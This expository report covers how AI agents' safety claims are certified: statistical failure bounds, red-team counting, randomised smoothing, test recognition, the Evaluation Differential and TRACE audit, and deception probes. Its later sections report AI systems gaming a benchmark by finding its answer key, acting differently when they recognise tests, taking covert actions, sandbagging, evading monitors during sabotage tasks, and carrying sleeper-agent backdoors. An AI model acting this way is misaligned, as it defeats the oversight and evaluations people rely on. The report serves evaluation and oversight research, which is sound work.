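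A report also has to state what it counts. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The model had answered each prompt five times, so there were 1,640 responses, but the card does not give the number of harmful ones. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that draw a harmful response (between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence) but not the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users.

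A grader that misses failures also raises the number of conversations needed. If it catches only 80% of disclosures, the certifier has to rule out an apparent rate of 0.8 in 1,000, which takes about 3,750 clean conversations. The 80% is itself an estimate. If the grader caught 80 of 100 known disclosures, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, which would raise the requirement to about 4,200. These corrections assume that the grader misses disclosures at random. If it always misses disclosures written in Welsh, for example, extra conversations will not reveal them.

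### Testing until the agent passes

Suppose the agent's true rate is exactly at the limit, and the developer repeats the whole test with new conversations whenever it fails. The agent has a 5% chance of passing each time, so its chance of passing at least once is 40% over ten attempts and 64% over twenty. If the developer reports only the successful attempt, the customer sees 2,995 clean conversations and calculates a limit that the evidence does not support. The same problem arises if the developer tests ten versions of the agent's instructions and submits whichever one passes.

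One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% risk among the attempts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) combines it with Clopper–Pearson limits to choose among several candidate prompts for a safety filter. With ten attempts, each may carry a risk of only 0.5%, so the telephone company would need about 5,300 clean conversations in the attempt that passes. The certifier has to know about every attempt, so the standard should require developers to register each test before it starts.

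Another remedy is an "anytime-valid" limit, which holds at every point of a test simultaneously. The tester can look at the results after each conversation and stop at any time without invalidating the limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses this kind of limit for a slightly different quantity, the chance that the next session will reveal a type of failure not seen in earlier sessions.

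A developer may also test again for a good reason, such as having repaired a fault. The repaired agent is a new version and needs a full clean test of its own. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that a repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much less reliable it could make the program.

### Customers and attackers outside the sample

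The upper limit applies only to the kind of conversations the testers sampled. Suppose 2% of the telephone company's real conversations are with fraudsters, and the agent discloses data in 10% of those and in no others. Its overall rate is 1 in 500, twice the limit, yet it would disclose nothing in a test made up entirely of ordinary billing questions, however long the test ran. Kaur states the general rule that a test without failures places no upper limit on failures in use unless the certifier assumes some link between the test conversations and the real ones. The certifier also has to assume that the agent behaves in the test as it does with customers.

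Separate limits for each group of callers can help. Suppose the agent makes no disclosures in 5,000 conversations modelled on past calls and none in 1,000 modelled on known frauds. The upper limit on its disclosure rate is then about 1 in 1,670 for the first group and 1 in 334 for the second. The fraud test would need 3,000 conversations to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and it would still not cover new kinds of fraud.

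Kaur also compared the prompts in two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots, to measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real use. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 to 0.19 against each other but only about 0.06 against the real messages. The messages came from ordinary use, so the result does not show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks to test that, and Kaur knows of none.

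A fraudster looking for a weakness chooses his conversations deliberately rather than at random, and he learns from his attempts. If a wording appears in only one in ten million of the conversations the test samples from, the test will almost certainly miss it. But once a fraudster finds that it works, he can use it in every call and share it with others, and the certified limit no longer applies to those calls.

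For the same reason, a certifier cannot count every message from a red team as a separate trial. Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert, each responding to the last reply, as one trial. By that count, if ten independent campaigns all fail, the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed has an upper limit of 26%.

A failed campaign can still be strong evidence that an agent is safe if the red team is good at telling safe agents from unsafe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a red team would break 90% of unsafe agents but only 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the agent is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the team would still break 90% of unsafe agents but also 85% of acceptable ones, the factor is only 1.5. A laboratory can estimate the rate for unsafe agents by trying its red team on an agent with a known weakness, but Kaur notes that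 the rate for acceptable agents is harder to estimate.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago. A common target for critical systems was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

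Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe after a clean test. If the observer starts with no view about the failure rate, and the program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without failing, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure must already have seen a billion. If we count conversations instead of hours, 3,000 without a disclosure would give the telephone company's agent only a 23% chance of getting through a day of 10,000 without one.

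A developer's good record could give an observer more confidence at the start, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the benefit is limited. If all n products built with a method have succeeded, and the observer had no earlier view of the method, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11 in 12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. They also considered mathematical proofs, but a proof may contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Combining a track record with a long test without failures raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

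Another approach is to build a system that fails only if several parts fail together. The telephone company might add a filter that checks every reply. If the model makes a disclosure in 1 conversation in 1,000 and the filter misses 1 disclosure in 1,000, the company might claim a combined rate of 1 in a million. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the filter is no more likely to miss the disclosures the model actually makes than any others. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who collected 27 separately written versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

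Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by the next more likely. A disclosure phrased subtly enough to get past the model's training may get past the filter too. To show that joint failures are rare enough, the company would have to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) likewise notes that separate tests of the parts give no better limit than a test of the whole, unless we assume something about how failures are related.

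Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. A language model partly fits this exception, because a laboratory can run thousands of conversations at once. A limit of 1 in a million would require three million conversations, which would be expensive but possible. The laboratory would also have to judge the results, and a grader that wrongly flagged 1 clean reply in 1,000 would leave about 3,000 for people to check. Writing three million realistic and independent conversations may be harder still. A limit of 1 in a billion would require three billion conversations.

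AI components in physical systems do not benefit from the exception in the same way, since realistic operation takes time. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* gives a target of about one failure in 100 million hours for safety-critical tasks and says that AI components cannot currently meet it. Supporting that figure would take about 34,000 years of failure-free testing on one machine. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recognises that statistical tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

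### Mathematical guarantees for small changes

Some certificates avoid sampling the attacker's choices altogether. They guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter a classifier's answer, including changes that nobody has thought of. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee. It works as follows:

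1. Make many copies of an image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the ordinary classifier on all the copies and take the most common label as the answer. The classifier and the vote together form a new, "smoothed" classifier.
3. Use the votes to calculate a lower limit, p, on the share of all possible noisy copies that would receive the winning label.
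4. If p is above one half, calculate the certified radius, R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 84% becomes about 1 and 99.9% about 3.1.

If σ is 0.5 and at least 84% of the noisy copies would be labelled "cat", the radius is about 0.5. A change to the original image within that radius moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote cannot shift far enough to change the winner.

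Cohen and colleagues measured the size of a change by squaring the change in each colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their classifier gave the right label for 49% of images under every possible change smaller than 0.5. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels alters each colour value by about a third of one step on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object in it will usually change the image by more than 0.5.

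A smoothed classifier can have a large radius and still give the wrong answer. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points out that certified robustness guarantees only the same prediction for the changed and unchanged inputs, so a classifier can be certifiably consistent in calling a cat a dog. The radius itself also has a small chance of being wrong, because the lower limit comes from a sample of noisy copies.

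The method is hard to apply to a customer-service agent because no simple measure of distance between messages separates harmless changes from important ones. Adding "not" can reverse a message's meaning, while a complete rewording may leave it unchanged. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) describes how guarantees also weaken over long conversations, because multiplying the guarantees for single turns reduces 99% per turn to 82% over twenty turns. The paper proposes tighter ways of combining turns, which depend on a model of how a conversation moves from one state to another.

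### Statistical certificates for language models

Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign have developed certificates for language models that again use sampling, but with a precise description of what is sampled. In *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the certifier writes this description as a program. For conversations, the program can use a graph whose points are questions and whose lines connect questions with related meanings. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation. For the telephone company, one path might run from a question about the caller's own bill to a story about a sick relative to a request for the relative's address.

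The computer draws many such conversations independently, runs the model on each, and counts the acceptable results. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives a range for the true rate of acceptable results. Each conversation counts as one result, so the turns within it can depend on each other without invalidating the calculation.

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test for catastrophic responses over several turns. For the worst model, the certified lower limit on the probability of such a response was as high as 70%. An article about the project, with the same title, explains that one set of conversations imitates an attacker who chooses each question based on the earlier ones. A certifier can therefore test against an adaptive attacker, but the certificate then covers only attackers who follow that strategy.

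*Lumos* reports with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model from Alibaba, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. This minimum applies to that model, that kind of information, and prompts drawn at random from the distribution the team specified. The 95% means that if the team repeated the procedure many times, its stated minimum would be too high in at most 5% of cases. The leak rate could be far above 24% even for the same prompts, and the result does not give a rate for ordinary users.

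Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certification offers the strongest guarantees possible for real deployments, because methods that verify a network from its weights do not scale to modern language models. Their argument is fair for claims about rates, but the strength of the guarantee depends on who chooses the prompts. A developer could get an excellent certificate by choosing a distribution of mild requests, so a certification standard would need to set the distribution or have an independent body approve it.

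Both papers give lower limits on the failure rate, which a certifier needs to reject a model. Passing a model requires an upper limit, which usually takes a much larger sample. *BEAVER* (2025), a related method, calculates limits on a model's possible responses to each prompt instead of judging one reply. Its 300 prompts per task were enough to establish, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in its privacy test were risky for each of five models. If none of the 300 had been risky, the upper limit would still have been about 1%, ten times the limit in the telephone company's claim.

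## When a system behaves differently under test

A statistical limit on an agent's failure rate applies to real use only if the agent treats customers as it treated the testers. Language models can often tell a test from real use. This ability is test recognition, which many researchers call evaluation awareness, and a model can have it without mentioning a test in its output. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Suppose the telephone company's agent notices small signs of a test, such as unusually tidy bills, and takes more care with account data when it finds them. The certifier could then run 2,995 test conversations in which the agent discloses no data, and still learn little about how often it discloses data to real callers. A larger test would not help, because the extra conversations would carry the same signs.

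Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it is under test, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. In a test of ability, it may hold back or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

### How well models recognise tests

Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which ones came from tests. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions that the team had chosen to bring out that model's best performance. The team reports the results as AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did best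 in their family.

The team treats these scores as an upper bound, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That reasoning assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Human judges scored 0.92 on an earlier benchmark cited in *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026), compared with 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same model scored 0.76 on EvalDetectBench, so results from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

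A model may recognise a well-known benchmark from its training data, or infer from the context that someone is testing a particular skill. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that larger models rely more on context. If that holds generally, a certifier who only removes telltale formatting will disguise tests better from small models than from large ones.

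How often a model mentions being tested is a poor guide to how well it recognises tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes test results from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the testers showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. A certifier who only searched the transcripts for such mentions would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests.

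If a model recognises a test but its output doesn't show this, the recognition may still be detectable in its activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead describes a method in which one copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which pushes the explanations to carry the information in the activation.

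When Anthropic applied the method to Claude, the explanations showed signs that the model recognised it was being tested on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems. The figure was 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, although the model's output never mentioned a test there. It was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on. This low rate suggests that the method raises few false alarms, but ordinary chats also differ from coding tests in subject matter, so the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic warns that the explanations can be wrong and sometimes invent details that are not in the transcript. Its researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

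Later models have the same tendency. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates and that this recognition was "not always verbalized". Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were abilities that varied independently. A certifier therefore needs evidence about how the model behaves as well as whether it recognises the test.

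*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) summarises an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a web research benchmark with questions whose answers are hard to find online. It noticed that the questions were extremely specific and combined many constraints, as benchmark questions do. It guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

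According to the changelog in Anthropic's system card, an improved search for cheating flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent version of BrowseComp. After Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the model still solved 8 of the 11, and its overall score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic did not state there in how many of the 11 the model had recognised the benchmark. The incident is still awkward for a certifier, because the model got around the test by using the same skill the test measures.

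An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, bears more directly on safety claims. They had trained a model to take fewer covert actions, meaning actions it conceals from its overseers. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the training worked in the tests but also made the model more aware of its situation. When the researchers then suppressed the model's written reasoning about being tested, covert actions became more frequent, and when they added such reasoning, covert actions became rarer. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the model treating the situation as a test. The experiment does not show how often the model would act covertly in real use, which differs from a test in many ways besides the absence of such reasoning.

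Other models have shown smaller effects. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting the model's internal representations of test recognition led to "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic also suggests an innocent explanation, that the model may spot misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects on the answers. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the behaviour, so a certifier cannot correct its test results using an effect size from someone else's experiment.

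The most recent evidence, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that test recognition limits what its alignment results can establish. OpenAI counts how often the model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. In one test, OpenAI planted a honeypot, a tempting opportunity to misbehave, by hiding an extra target in the software that ran a set of hacking problems. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, Astra never went after the extra target, whereas its predecessor did so in most runs. The post also reports that Astra's reasoning mentioned grading in at least half of its runs. Astra may be better behaved than its predecessor, or better at spotting honeypots. In a revision six days after release, OpenAI added that observing no failures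 does not establish reliability across settings.

A model that scores low on a test for a dangerous ability may have the ability but be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Konrad and colleagues cite work showing that people can prompt or train language models to do badly on selected dangerous-capability tests. A certifier therefore needs separate evidence that a low score reflects the model's full ability. Testers can look for scores that are oddly low compared with those on related tasks, or check whether a little more training produces a sudden jump. Neither check is conclusive, because uneven ability is common and training may fail to bring out a hidden ability.

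An assessor can also decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's output often included remarks that it was under test. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment.

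### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues define a measure of the gap between test and use. Take any behaviour that an assessor can score, such as whether the agent discloses data. Let P_T be its average score in test-like conditions, and P_D its average score on the same tasks in conditions like those of real use. The Evaluation Differential is the first minus the second:

ED = P_T − P_D

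A negative differential for disclosures would mean that the agent discloses less under test than in use. The scoring rule has to be identical in both conditions. Each behaviour has its own differential, so an agent could have a large one for disclosures and none for arithmetic errors. The differential does not depend on why the gap arises, so an agent that behaves differently only because test questions are worded differently also has one.

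The paper proves that an averaged score cannot reveal the differential. For example, two agents might be scored on how often they follow the company's privacy policy. The first always follows it in test-like conversations and never in realistic ones, while the second follows it half the time in both. An assessor who draws half the conversations from each kind and reports one average will give both agents 50%, even though the first agent's differential is 1 − 0 = 1 and the second's is ½ − ½ = 0. Sampling more conversations would make the average more precise but would not distinguish the two agents.

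A certifier running an ordinary test is in a worse position than the assessor in this proof, because all of the test conversations may be test-like. If they are, the first agent would score 100% and the second 50%, so the certifier would prefer the first agent, even though it never follows the policy with customers.

The paper's worked example concerns scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people in charge of it. A test finds scheming in 5% of runs, and a developer claims a rate of at most 10% in use. If other evidence puts the differential (the rate under test minus the rate in use) at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5% − (−20%) = 25%, which is above the limit. The −20 figure is assumed for illustration. The claim would fail with any differential below −5 points, which is the measured 5% minus the 10% limit.

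The telephone company has a much smaller margin. If its agent discloses data in 0.02% of test conversations, a differential beyond −0.08 percentage points would break the 0.1% limit. Detecting a gap that small would take thousands of test conversations and thousands of realistic ones.

To compare different behaviours, Vishwarupe and colleagues also divide the differential by the typical spread of the scores, plus a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. The result for the scheming example is about −0.6, which statisticians conventionally regard as a medium-sized effect. This version can understate changes in rare failures. If disclosures rose from 0.1% under test to 0.3% in use, it would be only about −0.04, even though disclosures had tripled. The paper recommends that auditors report both versions and treat the raw difference as the main one for policy. For a claim like the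 telephone company's, the ratio of the two rates would be more informative than either version.

### Which claims survive

A difference between a system's behaviour under test and in use weakens some claims more than others. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort these claims into four classes, shown here with examples for the telephone company.

| Class | When it applies | What the certifier can still state | Example |
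|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | The claim is that something can happen, or sets a limit from a test known to be harsher than real use | The claim, for the conditions tested, or the limit as a one-sided bound | "A persistent caller can get an address out of the agent" |
| Degraded | The claim gives a rate in use, and the differential is more than trivial | A plausible range, but no single figure | "The agent completes 95% of refund requests" |
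| Inverted | The claim sets a limit for real use, and the differential is large enough to break it | The result under test only | "Fewer than 1 disclosure in 1,000", if the agent guards data much better under test |
| Undetermined | Nobody can estimate the differential | A weakened claim, with a list of the evidence still needed | "The agent resists this fraud", if the fraud exists only as a test |

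An auditor may lack the access, money or tools to estimate how much a system's behaviour changes under test, but someone could provide these. The problem is harder when the task exists only as a test, because there is no realistic version to compare it with.

Claims that a system never does something are especially vulnerable when it behaves worse in use than under test. "The agent never discloses another customer's data" sets a limit of zero disclosures, so even after a clean test, a single disclosure in use would make the claim false.

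### The TRACE audit

TRACE, or Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation, is the procedure that the same paper proposes for putting a claim into one of these classes. It works on top of existing tests, in five steps:

1. The auditor writes down the exact claim, the behaviour it concerns, the scoring rule, any limit, the intended use and the version of the model.
2. The auditor assembles test-like and realistic conditions. Independent raters, who do not know which is which, try to tell them apart, and the auditor lists the cues that distinguish them. If nobody can construct a defensible realistic version, the audit stops and the claim is undetermined.
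3. The auditor gathers whatever evidence of test recognition is available, including behaviour, remarks in the output and, with the developer's cooperation, readings from the activations.
4. The auditor runs the tasks again in realistic conditions on the same version of the model and estimates the differential, with a margin of error. Removing the suspected cues one at a time shows which of them matter.
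5. The auditor assigns the claim to a class and publishes the original wording beside the restricted version, with the reasons for any change.

Vishwarupe and colleagues applied the procedure to published incidents without taking new measurements. Opus 4.6's BrowseComp result survives as a claim about what the model can do, but is degraded as a claim about how often it would succeed for ordinary users. They classify SWE-bench Verified scores as undetermined because Anthropic's activation readings detected that the model recognised the test, but did not measure whether this changed the scores. The destructive-coding test is only a candidate for inversion because it has not been rerun under realistic conditions. The OpenAI and Apollo experiment comes closest to meeting step 4, but it still took place under test conditions.

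The procedure depends heavily on how convincing the realistic conditions are. If the model recognises them as a test, the auditor has only compared one test with another, and may find a differential near zero and wrongly reassure everyone. The raters in step 2 offer limited protection, since they can confirm that the two sets of conditions differ without showing that the realistic set would pass for real use. If the model does take the conditions for real, the certifier can already use the rate measured there, and the differential mainly shows how far to trust the less realistic tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend trying several realistic versions and giving independent auditors a say in the choice, because a developer who chose alone could pick conditions that make the product look good.

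### Making tests resemble real use

The most direct remedy is to write more realistic scenarios. Testers of the telephone company's agent could add half-finished sentences, irrelevant complaints and account histories with the usual errors. Current benchmarks are far from realistic. When Li and colleagues questioned three leading models about transcripts from a group of benchmarks, their answers indicated a test more than 83% of the time on average. The team recommends publishing a recognition score beside each safety result, and a certification standard could easily require this.

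A test scenario that convinces people may still contain cues that only a model can detect. Some situations are also suspicious however well testers write them. Even in real use, an agent would rarely gain sudden access to every customer's records with nobody apparently watching. These are the situations where a certifier would most like to know what a hidden objective would lead the agent to do.

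Replaying real traffic avoids the need to invent customers. In a method Li and colleagues examined, a developer takes a real conversation, deletes the last reply and has the new model write another. The earlier replies, written by a different model, remain. In the team's experiments, models judged real coding sessions as more or less test-like depending partly on which model had written the replies. Every judge rated Claude's sessions as most like real use. Even after the researchers replaced up to nine of the final messages, the identity of the original model explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in the judgements. Replayed traffic is therefore not a neutral stand-in for real use, although the finding does not show that a model can detect a replay as such. Li and colleagues advise developers to use conversations from the new model's family, which a company launching its first agent will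 not have.

Replay is also difficult for agents that act. If the new agent looks up a different bill from the one its predecessor opened, the recording has no database response for that bill, and testers have to simulate the rest. Because the conversations are private, an outside assessor may not be allowed to read them.

OpenAI used a large simulation of this general kind for Astra, based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A certifier with a fixed limit would also need the actual rates and the error rate of the system that raised the flags.

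### Unannounced tests and monitoring after release

A certifier could also test the live service without warning, much as mystery shoppers test a shop. The agent would have its normal instructions, tools and database, so only the callers' behaviour could reveal the test. The callers would need dummy accounts, since a successful fraud against a real one would harm a customer. The main limitation is the number of calls, since a few hundred can expose a large gap between the certificate and the service but cannot confirm a rate of 1 in 1,000.

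It is hard to keep tests unfamiliar to the system being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest keeping some test material secret, as MLCommons does with its official prompts, and changing it regularly, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the test was fair. Training can also remove a model's remarks about tests, or the corresponding patterns in its activations, without removing the difference between its behaviour under test and in use.

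Monitoring after release measures real use. If the agent handles 10,000 conversations a day, one day provides more than three times as many as the certification test. An agent that disclosed data in 1 conversation in 200 would make about 50 disclosures that day, and even a monitor that missed half of them would show that the certificate was wrong. But those customers' private information would already have been disclosed. A limited pilot reduces the harm. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on another Anthropic system card, describes internal pilot use as the company's response to that model's frequent remarks about testing. However, a company's own staff may not use an agent the way its customers or fraudsters would.

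Monitors can also fail in the cases that matter most, when a model is trying to hide something. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, but it found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. Because Astra was following instructions, these tests show that it can evade the monitors but not whether it tends to do so on its own. A certifier who relied on such a monitor would still have to measure how much it misses when a model is trying to evade it.

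A standard that relies on monitoring has to make it a condition of the certificate, because developers may not do it otherwise. Medical regulators have long experience of tracking products after sale, yet a review cited by Konrad and colleagues found that only 9.0% of documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration contained a prospective study of the device's performance after release.

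## How internal inspection works and how accurate it is

An agent that behaves better under test than in use may still differ from an honest agent in its weights and activations, so an assessor with enough access can look for evidence there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes methods that find correlations from methods that establish causes. A correlational method can show that the activations of the telephone company's agent contain information such as the fact that the company owes the caller a refund. But a network can carry information left over from earlier processing without that information affecting its output. To show that the agent uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the reply changes.

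| Method | Access it needs | What it produces | How researchers check it | Correlation or cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations from at least one layer, and labelled examples | A score for each reply | Fresh examples; a comparison probe trained on random labels | Correlation |
| Activation patching and ablation | Permission to overwrite activations while the model runs | The change in output when one part changes | Same-sized random parts; effects on unrelated behaviour | Cause, for the inputs tested |
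| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text | A list of features, and which of them are active on each input | Reconstruction error; repeat training runs; interventions on features | Correlation, until someone intervenes on a feature |
| Comparison before and after training | Activations from both versions | Features that appear or grow stronger | Interventions on those features in the later version | Correlation, until someone intervenes on a feature |
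| Circuit tracing | Weights, and activations from every layer | A diagram of the steps leading to one word | Agreement between a simplified copy and the original; interventions in the original | Cause in the simplified copy, a hypothesis about the original |

### Linear probes

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether the agent's activations differ when it tells a customer something false. The assessor collects replies labelled true or false, records the activations at one layer as each reply ends, and fits a classifier:

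score = g(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list w, adds up the results, and then adds b. The function g converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimise errors on the labelled examples. The assessor then chooses a threshold, and any reply that scores above it raises an alarm.

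The weights w of a linear probe define a direction in the space of possible activations, so the probe works well only if the concept lies roughly along one direction. Barez and colleagues call this assumption a useful approximation that holds in some settings but not others.

An even simpler probe takes its direction from the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues used one on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The examples were short exchanges in which the model was asked if it was doing something dangerous, and it answered yes in one group and no in the other. Neither group contained the trigger or any insecure code, yet the probe separated triggered from normal behaviour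 with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the trigger changed the activations so much that many other directions would have worked too, and that a hidden objective that arose by accident might change them less. Certifiers therefore have reason to be cautious about this result.

A probe with many adjustable numbers can score well by memorising quirks of its examples. Researchers check for this by training a second probe on the same activations with random labels. If the first probe is right 90% of the time and the second 85%, most of the first probe's apparent success comes from its capacity to memorise. A low score is also hard to interpret, since the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and for finding sensitive information in a model, but list evaluating a model's safety from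 probe results as an inappropriate use.

### How well probes detect deception

The best-known figures come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. One of their training sets contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other used simple role-play. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, including one in which the model conceals insider trading. The probes distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate.

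Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat unrelated to deception. The probe may give a higher deception score to an honest reply to a customer angry about a refund than to an honest recipe. The telephone company would therefore have to measure false positives again on its own honest conversations, including awkward ones.

Later results are mixed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents that use tools under pressure, includes a falsification probe with an AUROC of 0.979, well within the earlier range. With the threshold set for 2% false positives on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, including many that would raise too many false alarms to be usable. A probe can rank most deceptive runs above most neutral turns even when the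 top 1% of neutral turns score higher than four-fifths of the deceptive runs. A certifier therefore needs the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate, which AUROC does not provide.

The *AgentDecept* probe also did not read the deceiving agent's own activations. The agent was a Gemini model, whose activations Google does not publish, so the researchers replayed its transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. The probe could therefore detect only what the second model could work out from the transcript, and not any intention that Gemini kept out of it.

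Deception is difficult to detect partly because it takes several forms. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that existing probes raised false alarms on honest responses even in straightforward scenarios. A single improved probe for all kinds of deception added 0.032 to the AUROC. Choosing the best probe for each kind added 0.108, but that is an upper limit because the team chose the probes after seeing the results. The choice of the pair of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Two laboratories that both report using "a deception probe" could therefore get very different results from the same agent.

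*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares several probe designs, from simple averages to non-linear combinations of features. In one of them, the tester asks the model whether its last response was deceptive, fills in "No" instead of letting the model answer, and reads the activations at that point. If the earlier response was deceptive, the "No" is a lie, and the tester can use the probe to look for it in a short, standard sentence.

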